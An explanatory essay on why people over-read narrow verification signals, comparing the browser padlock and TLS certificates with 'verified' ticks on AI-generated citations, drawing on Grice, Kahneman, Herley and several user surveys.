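# Why partial verification signals are over-read, from browser padlocks to AI citation checks

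## What the padlock and the citation check each verify

A partial verification signal shows users that one narrow check has passed. The best known is the padlock, the browser icon that marks an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar (Google's Chrome has replaced it with a neutral icon). Some AI tools now put a tick or a "verified" label beside a reference once a program has found the cited work in a database. People over-read such a signal when they take it as evidence for something the check did not test, for instance that the website is honest or that the cited work supports the sentence that cites it.

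Suppose someone follows a link in an email to paypal-login.com and finds a copy of PayPal's sign-in page. The browser's padlock is accurate, since the connection is encrypted and the certificate belongs to whoever registered paypal-login.com, in this case a thief. Later the same person asks an AI system whether magnesium helps with sleep. The system says yes and cites a real paper. A citation checker finds the paper, matches the authors and the year, and marks the reference as verified, but the paper contains nothing about sleep. Both checks worked correctly, but the person was misled because neither tested whether the site belonged to PayPal or whether the paper supported the answer.

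Phishing sites, which trick people into handing over passwords, often have the certificates behind the browser padlock. TechTarget's *DV certificates abused, but policing may not be possible* reported that Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer, had given more than 15,000 certificates to sites with "PayPal" in the domain name. Vincent Lynch, an analyst at The SSL Store, thought "more than 99%" of those sites existed for phishing. Citations can also be real but misleading. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that AI can cite a real court case for a point the case doesn't make.

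### How the padlock comes to appear

HTTPS is ordinary web traffic inside a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, lists what the channel should provide. The browser authenticates the server, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can alter the data on the way without detection. All of this should hold even if an attacker controls the entire network in between. A typical new connection goes like this:

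1. The browser sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, and the server answers with its own. Each side combines the halves into the same secret keys. An eavesdropper who copied both halves still cannot work the keys out.
2. The server sends its certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers have agreed to rely on, vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name.
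3. The server signs the whole exchange so far with the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate, but cannot produce this signature.
4. Each side sends a code computed over the exchange, which would expose any tampering. If the codes, the signatures and the domain name all match, the page loads and the padlock appears.

The TLS standard lets the designers of protocols that run on top of TLS decide how to interpret certificates. The TLS handshake proves that the server holds a certain key. How much that shows about the server's owner depends on what the certificate authority checked before signing the certificate.

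Most websites have a domain-validated certificate, which shows only that its holder controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes an issuing process that runs without human intervention, so nobody looks at the site. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for a domain such as example.com, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge. The most common kind, according to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, is a token that the software must publish in a file at a set address on the site. Let's Encrypt then looks for the file from several points on the network, because this check cannot use HTTPS and an attacker could more easily subvert a single route. If the token is there, the software sends a signed request containing the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

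A padlock can also rest on a domain check that is more than a year old. Since March 2026, the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, have let a CA reuse a domain check for up to 200 days and then issue a certificate that lasts up to 200 more. These limits fall in stages until March 2029, when they reach 10 days for reusing a check and 47 days for a certificate.

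### What the padlock leaves out

Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, wrote in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a domain-validated certificate carries no information about a site's reputation, real-world identity or safety, and that many people believe it should. He also argued that CAs could not provide that assurance, because content changes faster than certificates do, a single page can be malicious on an otherwise harmless site, and an applicant whom one CA rejects can go to a laxer one. Let's Encrypt screened applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for a few years, partly to reassure people who disagreed with him, but stopped in January 2019.

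A deeper reason for the gap is the kind of attacker that internet protocols are designed to resist. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, describe the usual assumption that the computers at both ends are secure and the attacker has nearly complete control of the connection between them. On a phishing site, the attacker controls one of the ends, so TLS delivers the password, private and unaltered, to the thief. TLS also delivers an infected file intact. Its protection stops at the server, so it doesn't affect whether the company there sells or loses the data. Rescorla and Korver complain that people speak of security as one monolithic property when it is a set of "related but somewhat independent properties".

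Even good short explanations of HTTPS can differ on what it guarantees. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 real users' security questions to five language models, ten times each. Asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 answered in one run that it guarantees encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. The first is better, because encryption alone doesn't establish which domain the user is connected to.

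That link helps only a user who reads the domain. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, a Google study of browser signs, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) write that users should check both that the address is google.com and that the padlock is present before typing a Google password. Users need to read the registrable domain, the part of the address that somebody had to register. In accounts.google.com that is google.com, so Google controls the address. In paypal-login.com it is the whole name, which anyone could have bought.

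### What an extended validation certificate adds

An extended validation (EV) certificate also ties the domain to a named legal entity. The CA checks the applicant's identity against outside records, which takes days or weeks and costs more. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) aim to provide reasonable assurance that a specific entity controls the site, and to identify that entity by details such as its name, business address, place of incorporation and registration number.

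Under the same guidelines, an EV certificate gives no assurance that the named entity is actively doing business, complies with the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV FAQ* gives the example of a certificate that names "Bob's Websites". A visitor can be sure that Bob's Websites controls the site, but cannot know whether Bob is offering something useful or tricking people. The CA will revoke the certificate once it learns that Bob is cheating people, but this does little for those he has already cheated.

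The guidelines also give EV certificates the secondary purpose of helping to establish the "legitimacy" of a business and to address phishing. A verified name and address help with this because they make fraud harder and give the police somewhere to start, but readers can easily take "legitimacy" to mean more than that.

The lack of an EV certificate also doesn't count against a site. The Forum itself cannot get one because it is an unincorporated association that never registered anywhere. A correct name can still confuse people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named "Intuit Inc."

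The padlock and the EV name are passive indicators, which appear in the interface without interrupting the user. An active warning, such as a browser's full-page alert about a bad certificate, interrupts the user when a check fails.

### The questions a citation raises

A reference in an AI answer raises six separate questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its details right (authors, title, year, venue)?
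3. Did the system read it?
4. Does the passage support the claim?
5. Does the source still stand, or has a journal retracted it or a court overturned it?
6. Is the claim true?

An existence check tests whether a cited source exists and its bibliographic details match a record, which answers questions 1 and 2. A support check tests whether the cited source backs the claim attached to it, which answers question 4. Neither check answers the other three questions.

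*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who mark computing dissertations, describes an existence check that doesn't require opening the cited paper. The marker looks up the reference's web address or digital identifier in an index such as Crossref or Google Scholar, and flags the reference if no reasonable version of the title turns up a result. If the reference is found, the marker compares its authors, year, venue and page numbers with the index record.

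Checkers disagree even about what passes this check. *CiteCheck* (2026), which sorts references into exact matches, minor hallucinations and major ones, would call a real paper cited with the wrong year a minor hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts such a reference as real, and reserves "fabricated" for cases such as a real title with another work's authors. In *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, the label would depend on whether the annotators considered the year a critical detail.

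A failed lookup is ambiguous as well. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, argues that tools must separate "not found" from "not checked", since otherwise they will accuse real works that no index happens to cover. The same audit found two distorted references that carried the correct identifier of the real work they distorted. Anyone who clicked through would have landed on a genuine paper. (Checkers also make plain mistakes on this narrow task, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found.)

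Unlike an existence check, a support check needs the text of the cited work. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats it as claim verification, in which the sentence around the citation is the claim, the cited work is the evidence, and the task is to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. A source can pass every test of existence and fail this one, as the magnesium paper did. Because a passage has to exist before it can support anything, a tick for support implies most of what a tick for existence does. The label "verified" would fit either tick. *CiteCheck* states that it tests existence and details but not support.

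It is harder to tell from outside whether the system read the source. A language model can produce a correct reference from its training without opening the source, and one that searches the web may have seen only an abstract. A log of the pages it fetched would help, but finding the reference in a database would not.

A source that exists and supports the claim may have been retracted. An existence check could still pass it, because the record remains and the details match. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three major models offline and found that they could rarely report a retraction, even of a high-profile article. The finding applies to models working from memory, since versions with web search can look up retractions.

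Truth comes last because a source can be wrong even when the citation is perfect in every other respect. A true statement can also be cited to an invented reference.

### Free Law Project's table of legal mistakes

Law offers the clearest public statement of which check catches what. Free Law Project is a US non-profit that runs CourtListener, a large free database of court opinions. In November 2026 it published an article by Hicks with a table of four mistakes that AI makes in legal work:

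| Mistake | What it looks like | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | The case does not exist | Citation Lookup, a free tool on CourtListener |
| Misstated case | The case is real but does not support the point | Careful reading of the case |
| Bad law | The case is real but a court has overturned it or set it aside | A commercial citator, a service that tracks the later history of cases (Free Law Project is building a free one) |
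| Weak argument | The brief concedes or drops a point and hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Only fake citations have a free automatic remedy. The other problems require a person's time or a paid subscription, at least until the free citator is ready. None of the six citation questions covers weak arguments, because a brief can concede the case even when all its citations are sound.

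The organisation's own tool, Citation Lookup, confirms that a case exists and shows the user where to read it, but Hicks says, "It doesn't check whether the case supports the point it's cited for."

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person says or believes about how dependable a system is, while reliance is whether the person acts on the system's output. A person can have either without the other. A lawyer may say that he distrusts AI and still file its draft without reading it, and someone else may believe that the padlock means "safe" and never type a password into the site.

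Thompson and colleagues measured both reliance and trust. In a field experiment on Chrome, they measured reliance by recording whether people left a page, submitted a form or let the browser fill in their card details. In separate surveys, they asked how comfortable people would feel logging in, which is closer to trust.

Overreliance means acting on wrong output, so it depends partly on luck. If two people accept every ticked reference without opening it, and only one person's references are bad, only that person has over-relied. Over-reading is a mistake about what the check covered, and a person can make it without acting on anything. Researchers can therefore detect over-reading by surveying people about what a sign means, but they can detect overreliance only by observing what people do when the output is wrong.

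## Explanations of why a narrow check is read as a broad one

Surveys can show that people over-read a sign, but not why. Possible explanations come from the philosophy of language, the psychology of judgment, the ethics of trust and the economics of effort. They could all be partly right, but they imply different ways to stop the over-reading. The theories of language and judgment are general, so their predictions about padlocks and ticks go beyond what their originators wrote.

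### A sign as a remark in a conversation

The philosopher Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that people in conversation normally cooperate by saying what is needed at that point. From this Cooperative Principle he drew several maxims, such as being relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, and use that assumption to infer things the speaker didn't say.

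In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by his immobilised car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said it is open, but mentioning it would be pointless if she knew it was shut, so he concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. It can be false even when the statement is true, because the garage may be closed.

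The magnesium answer works in much the same way. A reader who wants to know whether magnesium helps with sleep sees a tick labelled "verified" beside the reference. A tick about anything else would seem out of place there, so the reader takes it to mean the answer is right. Like the garage, the paper exists but doesn't help the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* adds that people work out implicatures all the time, mostly without being aware of it.

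Grice's theory is hard to apply to a padlock because a padlock has no obvious speaker. On his definition, the speaker must expect the listener to be able to work out the implicature. The padlock's designers had no opinion about any particular shop, so strictly they implicated nothing about its honesty. The user only treats the icon as if someone had put it there to answer a question. The theory fits an AI tick better, because a company chose to display it beside a particular answer. Browser users also can't ask the padlock's designers what it means, and *The informative functions of research procedures* describes a similar problem in laboratories. Participants usually can't ask the experimenter what an instruction meant, so they may infer more from small cues than the experimenter intended.

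Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1991), in *Base Rates, Representativeness, and the Logic of Conversation*, tested whether people rely on weak information because they assume somebody meant it to be useful. They told 44 visitors to a psychology department's open house about a man drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The visitors read a short description of him, which mentioned sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the chance that he was an engineer. Those who thought a psychologist had written the description estimated 76% on average. Those who thought a computer had picked the same sentences at random from the psychologists' files estimated 40%, much closer to the 30% of the group who were engineers.

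The pattern reversed when the researchers presented the task as a statistics problem. The average was 55% for a researcher's description and 74% for the computer's, a gap that could easily be chance. Schwarz and colleagues think that people regard random sampling as a good method in statistics, but they had made no clear prediction for this case, and each group had only 11 people. The first result still fits poorly with a simple Gricean account of the padlock. Users who know that a browser draws the icon automatically should read less into it than users who imagine a person or company vouching for the site.

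In a second study, 48 students relied more on whichever information changed during the task. Their estimates averaged 73% when they saw two men from one group and 51% when they saw one man with two different groups. They apparently took the variation as a hint about what mattered. A tick that appears beside some references and not others is a similar hint.

Grice's theory can also predict the opposite of over-reading. In another of his examples, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy, since the teacher would have praised his philosophy if he could. Someone who knows that support checks exist could reason the same way about a label that reads "source found", and conclude that nobody checked for support. The word "verified" makes this inference harder because it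 doesn't name the check.

Implicatures can be cancelled. If the passer-by had added that the garage was probably shut, the man would have drawn no false conclusion. So if over-reading is an implicature, a note saying that nobody compared the paper with the claim should remove most of it. This is the prediction that most clearly sets the account apart. The reading should also change with the user's question, so the same padlock should suggest an honest seller to someone about to pay but very little to someone looking up a recipe.

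### An easy question in place of a hard one

The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one, usually without noticing. They call this attribute substitution. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. They may answer based on how easily such break-ups come to mind.

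People substitute an easier attribute for a hard one only when the two are related and the easier one comes to mind readily. The padlock meets both conditions. It is hard to judge from a website whether a shop is honest, but easy to see at a glance whether the page looks secure. Similarly, readers have to read at least some of a paper to find out whether it supports a claim, but they can tell immediately from a tick whether the paper exists.

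Kahneman's evidence includes an experiment about Tom W., a fictitious graduate student whose personality sketch made him resemble students in the less popular fields. One group of people ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. Graduate students in psychology then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew the sketch was based on high school tests of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mostly on the sizes of the fields. Instead, their ranking almost exactly matched the resemblance ranking, with a correlation of 0.97.

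The same design would work for signs. One group could rank a set of websites by how secure they look, and another could rank them by how likely they are to be honest. If people substitute the first judgment for the second, the two rankings should nearly match, even when the second group has good information about which kinds of site are often fraudulent.

Attribute substitution can happen without any false belief about the sign. Kahneman argues that people who substitute understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one, and that they adjust or drop their answer once they notice. So a well-timed reminder ("have you read the paper?") should help even though it contains no new information, while time pressure or a second task should make substitution more likely. Knowledge alone should help little, because Kahneman's graduate students knew enough statistics to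 do better and very few did. People with statistical training did much better on a related problem once the researchers simplified it enough to make the relevant rule obvious.

Supporters of the two theories disagree about experiments of this kind. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that laboratories exaggerate errors of judgment because experimenters present irrelevant information as though it mattered. He says the errors shrink or vanish when participants know that the usual norms of conversation do not apply. Kahneman considered whether people simply understand the question differently, but thought it highly unlikely that educated people use "probability" to mean similarity. The results from Schwarz and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Changing the conversational setting shifted the estimates considerably, but even the students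 who saw two different groups estimated 51% when the group was 30% engineers, which the researchers themselves counted as some neglect of the group's make-up.

Schwarz and colleagues also argued that these errors should cause little trouble in ordinary life, because most people who offer information try to make it relevant. That argument doesn't apply to phishing, where the person running the site wants the visitor to draw the wrong conclusion.

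The halo effect is a looser idea, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others. The closest idea in Kahneman's lecture is the affect heuristic, in which liking or disliking something stands in for a more complicated judgment. He describes a study that ranked 37 public causes by people's views of their importance, the donations people would make, their support for political action and the moral satisfaction of contributing. The four rankings were very similar, as they would be if people consulted the same feeling each time. If the padlock works through a halo, it should also improve opinions of things unrelated to security, such as a shop's prices or delivery times. People who merely answer "is it secure?" in place of "is it honest?" would have no reason to rate the delivery times any higher.

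### Trust because checking is possible

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, use an idea they credit to the philosopher Annette Baier, that people show trust by not monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair. Citations let readers monitor an AI answer, and Ding and colleagues argue that having this option raises trust even if readers never use it. They predicted that people would trust answers with citations more than answers without them, and that people who checked a citation would trust the answer less, because doubt prompts checking. They tested both predictions in an experiment with a live chatbot.

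A link between checking and low trust is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Doubters may check more, as the theory says, but people may also lose trust when they check and find a bad source.

People can sensibly trust something because others could inspect it. An open restaurant kitchen reassures diners who never look in, because the cooks know that somebody might. References in a published article get some of the same protection, since many people read the same list. But an AI system often writes its answer for one person. If that person doesn't open the source, probably nobody will, so being able to open it gives no protection.

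If this account is right, readers should trust a reference they can't open less than one with a working link, even if both have the same tick. Ding and colleagues combine the account with social proof, the idea that a citation looks like an endorsement by somebody else. An endorsement should still impress a reader who can't open the source, so removing the links would help to show which idea explains readers' trust. The monitoring account also suggests that a "verified" tick could reduce checking, because it gives the impression that someone has already checked.

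### Why ignoring a sign can be sensible

Checking takes effort, and Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are making a sound economic decision. He says that advice is worth following only if the effort is less than the harm it prevents. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year, with each victim losing ten hours. That averages six minutes a year per user, or about one second a day. Following advice that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if the advice works perfectly.

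His figures for phishing were similarly small. He put annual US losses at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Banks refunded most victims, so users' own losses were lower still. To spot phishing, users had to learn to read web addresses, and even then they could only sometimes tell that a site was bad and could never be sure that one was good.

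Herley was equally doubtful about certificate warnings. Nearly all of them came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates, and he found no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. He still saw some benefit in security advice, since strong passwords are better than weak ones, but he thought advisers treated users' time as if it had no value.

Herley's argument is weakest where it infers people's reasons from their behaviour. When people ignore advice, he concludes that they have weighed it and decided it isn't worth the effort. But he also cites evidence that many users don't notice the padlock, and people can't weigh a sign they haven't noticed. He could reply that people stop paying attention to things that never seem to matter. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any neglect would then support it.

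The averages also combine people with very different stakes. A lawyer who files a brief with a bad citation must answer for it herself, unlike a fraud victim whose bank refunds the loss. By Herley's rule, she should check citations much more carefully than someone looking up magnesium out of curiosity.

Herley explains why people ignore signs, and someone who never looks at the padlock can't over-read it. His argument is more useful for explaining why people who do notice a sign check no further. Someone who sees the padlock may not bother to read the address, and someone who sees a tick beside a citation may not bother to open the paper, even if both know that the sign covers only part of the question. If so, explaining the sign more clearly should change little, but people should check more when the stakes are higher or checking takes less effort.

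### When a sign is evidence

Someone who knows exactly what the padlock tests still has to decide how much it should raise her confidence that a site is honest. That depends on how often honest and fraudulent sites show one. Although the check behind the padlock doesn't test for honesty, the padlock is still evidence of it, but only if honest sites show it more often than fraudulent ones.

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 websites, 900 are honest and 100 are fraudulent, so a site picked at random has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The table compares a period when few sites have padlocks with one when most do.

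| | Padlocks are rare | Padlocks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sites with a padlock | 270 of 900 (30%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Fraudulent sites with a padlock | 5 of 100 (5%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Share of padlocked sites that are fraudulent | 5 of 275 (1.8%) | 85 of 940 (9%) |
| Share of sites without a padlock that are fraudulent | 95 of 725 (13%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Seeing a padlock cuts the risk that a site is fraudulent from 10% to 1.8% when padlocks are rare, but only to 9% when they are common. The check is the same in both periods, but the likelihood ratio, which is the share of honest sites with a padlock divided by the share of fraudulent sites with one, is different. In the first period the ratio is 6 (30% against 5%), so a padlock improves the odds that a site is honest from 9 to 1 to 54 to 1. In the second it is about 1.1 (95% against 85%), and the odds improve only to about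 10 to 1. A missing padlock is a stronger warning in the second period, because few honest sites still lack one.

Herley's paper suggests that the real web of 2009 was more like the first column. He found that hardly any of the phishing sites reported to PhishTank, a public list, used certificates. People who took the padlock as a sign of honesty at the time were over-reading it, since nobody had checked for honesty, but they would usually have been right. Phishers have since adopted HTTPS, so the same habit is now much less safe.

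A similar calculation, again with invented figures, applies to checking whether cited sources exist. Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims, each with one citation. Four of the cited sources don't exist, 30 exist but don't support the claim, and 66 exist and support it. Before any check, 34% of the claims lack support from their citation. A perfect existence check removes the four fake citations. The other 96 all get a tick, but 30 of them (31%) still don't support their claims.

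The check caught every fake source but barely reduced the risk that a claim was unsupported. If there had been 30 fake sources and four real but unhelpful ones, the same check would have cut the share of unsupported claims from 34% to 6%. How useful the tick is depends on which kind of mistake the system tends to make. If a system never cited a nonexistent source, every citation would pass, whether or not it supported the claim.

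Herley's rule can be applied to the first mix by assuming that opening a source takes five minutes and always reveals whether it supports the claim. Before the existence check, the reader has a 34% chance of finding a problem, so opening the source is worthwhile if relying on a bad citation would waste more than about 15 minutes of their time. After the check, the threshold rises to 16 minutes, so a reader who thought it worth opening sources before the tick appeared should nearly always still think so.

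### Misunderstanding a sign and overrating it

A reader who thinks a program has compared the paper with the claim has misunderstood the tick. Another reader may know that the program only looked the paper up, but overrate the tick because she thinks an AI system that cites real papers will nearly always describe them correctly. She may overestimate how many bad citations the check catches, or forget how common bad citations were to begin with.

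Grice's theory mainly explains why people misunderstand a sign, because it concerns what they take the sign to mean. Attribute substitution and the monitoring account can explain why people who understand the sign still give it too much weight. Herley's theory doesn't require either mistake, since users may judge the sign correctly and decide that looking further isn't worth the time.

The two errors also need different remedies. A label such as "source found, content not compared" should correct someone who misunderstands what was checked. Someone who understands the check but overrates the tick would need to learn how often ticked citations turn out to be unsupported. Surveys can easily miss this second error, because the person answers correctly when asked what the tick means. The mistake appears only when a researcher asks how many of 100 ticked citations fail to support their claims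 and the person gives too low a number, such as two or three.

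## Surveys: what people say the padlock and other signs mean

Surveys on four continents suggest that many people think the padlock shows more than an encrypted connection. It is harder to say how many, because the results depend heavily on how the researchers asked.

### Google's padlock survey

Google announced in 2018 that Chrome would eventually stop marking HTTPS pages as secure. In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, who worked at Google, tested the possible effects of this change. They surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users aged 18 to 64, showing them a picture of an online shop and asking them to imagine that they had never visited it and were wondering whether it was safe to order plants there.

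Respondents saw one of three versions of the browser, chosen at random. The first had the usual padlock in the address bar. The second had the neutral "tune" icon that Chrome now uses, which looks like a pair of sliders. The third had no icon. Everyone then went through the same steps:

1. They rated whether the shop seemed trustworthy and secure and whether they would probably continue with the order, and explained their ratings in their own words.
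2. They marked where on the screen they would click to learn more about the shop's security.
3. They saw a picture of Chrome's information panel, which opens when a user clicks the icon and states that the connection is secure. Then they rated the shop again.
4. They saw the padlock and ticked its meanings in a list.

In the last step, 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked that the connection was secure, and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% expected connection security and nothing else. Another 59% expected it along with other protections, and 30% expected other protections, such as phishing protection, but not connection security.

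Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that 89% had misconceptions about the padlock, which is probably too high. "The website is secure" can be a loose way of saying that the connection is secure, so someone who ticked both may have had one correct idea in mind. A list of options also prompts extra answers. Someone who has never wondered whether the padlock has anything to do with entering data may find that option plausible and tick it.

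The 30% are better evidence of misunderstanding, because the right answer was among the options and they didn't tick it. They had also just seen a panel stating that the connection was secure, and without that hint fewer people might have chosen connection security.

### What the missing padlock did to willingness to buy

The shop was the same in all three versions, but the icon strongly affected how many people said they would probably continue with their order.

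| Would probably continue with the order | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, before seeing the panel | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Those who had mentioned the padlock or its absence, before the panel | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| The same people, after the panel | 94% | 78% | 78% |

About a quarter of the people who saw no padlock mentioned its absence when they explained their ratings, and few of them would have bought anything. Among people who didn't mention the padlock, 61% of those shown no icon would have continued, compared with 63% of those shown one. So nearly all of the icon's effect came from people who noticed whether it was there. Some of them may have decided against the shop for other reasons and then named the missing padlock as a justification.

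The information panel reversed most of the effect. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, willingness to buy rose by 57 points in the tune group and 62 points in the group with no icon. The panel accurately described what the browser had checked, which did not include whether the shop was honest or would deliver the plants. It still made most of these doubters willing to buy from a shop they didn't know.

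Von Zezschwitz and colleagues take this as good news. They argue that browsers should explain connection security in the panel, which has room for precise wording, and make the panel easier to find. But the same figures suggest that precise wording doesn't prevent over-reading. "Connection is secure" describes only what the browser checked, and respondents seem to have assumed that it had checked more. The survey did not test a panel that also stated a limit, such as that the browser has no information about the seller.

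The size of the jump needs some caution because no group rated the shop twice without seeing the panel, and people who start with a very low rating have more room to move up. On phones, the panel also contained a small padlock, which 19% of respondents marked as helpful, so some people may have been reacting to the return of the familiar icon. On desktops, 30% marked the line about the certificate, although most described certificates only as something related to security.

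The second step shows how rarely people look at the web address, the part of the screen that identifies the site. When asked where they would click to learn more, half of those who saw the padlock chose it, but only 6% chose the address. Many judged the shop by its appearance. One person judged the site's security that way too, rather than using the padlock to judge the shop, and wrote that it looked "professional enough to have adequate security".

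People seldom think about an icon in the address bar, but the researchers had just asked these respondents to think about security. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may not apply to real browsing. They add that real shoppers want the goods and may be more willing to continue without a padlock. The ranking of the three versions is more dependable than the percentages, since everyone got the same prompt. In earlier Google surveys, reported in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked thousands of people about forty icons and seven pieces of text before proposing three new indicators for Chrome.

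### Asking without a list

A British survey let people explain the padlock in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Carroll (2023), in *Human-Browser Interaction*, questioned 528 web users, more than half of whom had a degree. Carroll reported in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that, of the 463 who answered the padlock question, 63% knew or thought they knew the meaning, but only 7% gave the correct one. Some said it meant the site was "trustworthy" or "genuine", or had no viruses or suspicious links.

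These people thought of the wrong meanings themselves, so the over-reading in Google's survey can't all have come from its list. But with an open question, somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. Carroll's journal paper reports that 69% of participants did not "fully understand" the padlock, a milder figure than the 7% suggests. The difference probably comes from how strictly she marked the answers. Someone who writes "secure page" might understand the padlock and be answering briefly, or might think the page is free of scams.

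### Agreement in twelve countries

Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, surveyed 12,351 people in twelve countries. They showed a picture of the padlock, explained that it marks HTTPS, and asked how far people agreed that "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy". On a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree), the average was 4.05 in India and above 3.5 in every other country except Israel, Germany and the US.

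An average of 3.5 lies between "neutral" and "mainly agree", so it doesn't show that most people firmly believe the statement. The population could lean slightly towards agreement, or it could be split. Herbert and colleagues think that people around the world are mostly uncertain about digital security and hold few outright misconceptions.

Some of the differences between countries may come from how readily people agree with survey statements. Respondents in India and China agreed most with the mistaken statements on many topics, from Wi-Fi to passwords. The researchers included true statements to balance the false ones, but only one of the five HTTPS statements was true. Someone who fully agreed with all five without thinking about them would get a misconception score of 4.2 out of 5.

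Respondents with professional IT experience were slightly more likely than others to hold misconceptions about HTTPS, and so were people who looked for information about digital security. Education made no significant difference. Herbert and colleagues suspect that people receive too much confusing advice. If so, explaining the padlock again may not help much.

### People who distrust the padlock

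Some people make the opposite mistake and think HTTPS protects them less than it does. For *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA* (2019), Krombholz, Busse and colleagues interviewed 18 ordinary users and 12 system administrators in Austria and Germany. They asked them to think aloud while drawing what happens when they send an encrypted message, shop online over HTTPS and use online banking. Drawing helps bring out what people know about technology but often can't easily put into words.

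Before analysing the drawings, the researchers predicted in writing that ordinary users would mention signs such as the padlock. Instead, these users ignored or distrusted the signs and greatly underestimated what HTTPS protects against. Many confused encryption, which hides the data, with authentication, which establishes who is at the other end. The paper's title gives one line of reasoning, that a bank wouldn't need a second login step (two-factor authentication, or 2FA) if HTTPS were secure. But the second step checks the customer's identity and doesn't encrypt the connection.

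Thirty interviews are too few to show how common a mistake is, but Herbert and colleagues later asked their large sample about a similar one. Respondents rated how much they agreed that online banking needs two login steps so that the connection is encrypted. Average agreement was 4.10 among German respondents, who believed the fewest misconceptions overall, and 4.03 among Saudi respondents.

The same person may doubt that encryption keeps hackers out and still over-read the padlock as a sign that a shop is genuine. Confusing encryption with authentication makes this easier, because someone who doesn't separate the two has no reason to ask which domain the browser has authenticated.

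### The words "privacy policy"

A privacy policy is a document in which a company states how it collects, uses and shares personal data. In many policies, the company says that it shares or even sells the data. People over-read the label "privacy policy" in a similar way to a citation, by treating the existence of a document as evidence of what it says. The label isn't a partial verification signal, though, because it doesn't indicate that anyone has checked anything.

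*Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together six US surveys on the subject. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that repeated the 2015 question. The table leaves out people who said they didn't know.

| Year | What the statement said a privacy policy means | Share who wrongly agreed |
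|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The site will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | The site will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | The site cannot share it without permission | 73% |
| 2012 | The site cannot share it without permission | 65% |
| 2014 | The company keeps all the information it collects confidential | 54% |
| 2015 | The site will not share it without permission | 63% |
| 2022 | The site will not share it without permission | 43% |

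Even with the strictest wording, which the Pew Research Center used in 2014, more than half of those who answered agreed. Turow told Pew that many people look only at the label and take the words "privacy policy" to mean that the site protects their privacy. In the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors suggested requiring companies that share data without permission to use a plainer label, such as "what we do with your information".

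In 2012, 62% of those who misunderstood the label thought that existing laws and company practices gave reasonable protection, compared with 40% of those who understood it. The survey can't show whether the label caused this confidence, because people who generally trust companies might be more likely to give both answers.

Most of these were true-or-false questions, which someone guessing at random gets wrong half the time. The share who really believed the false statement in 2015 could therefore have been anywhere from 26%, if everyone else guessed, to the full 63%, if nobody did. "True" was also always the wrong answer, so people who tend to agree with statements would have pushed the figures up.

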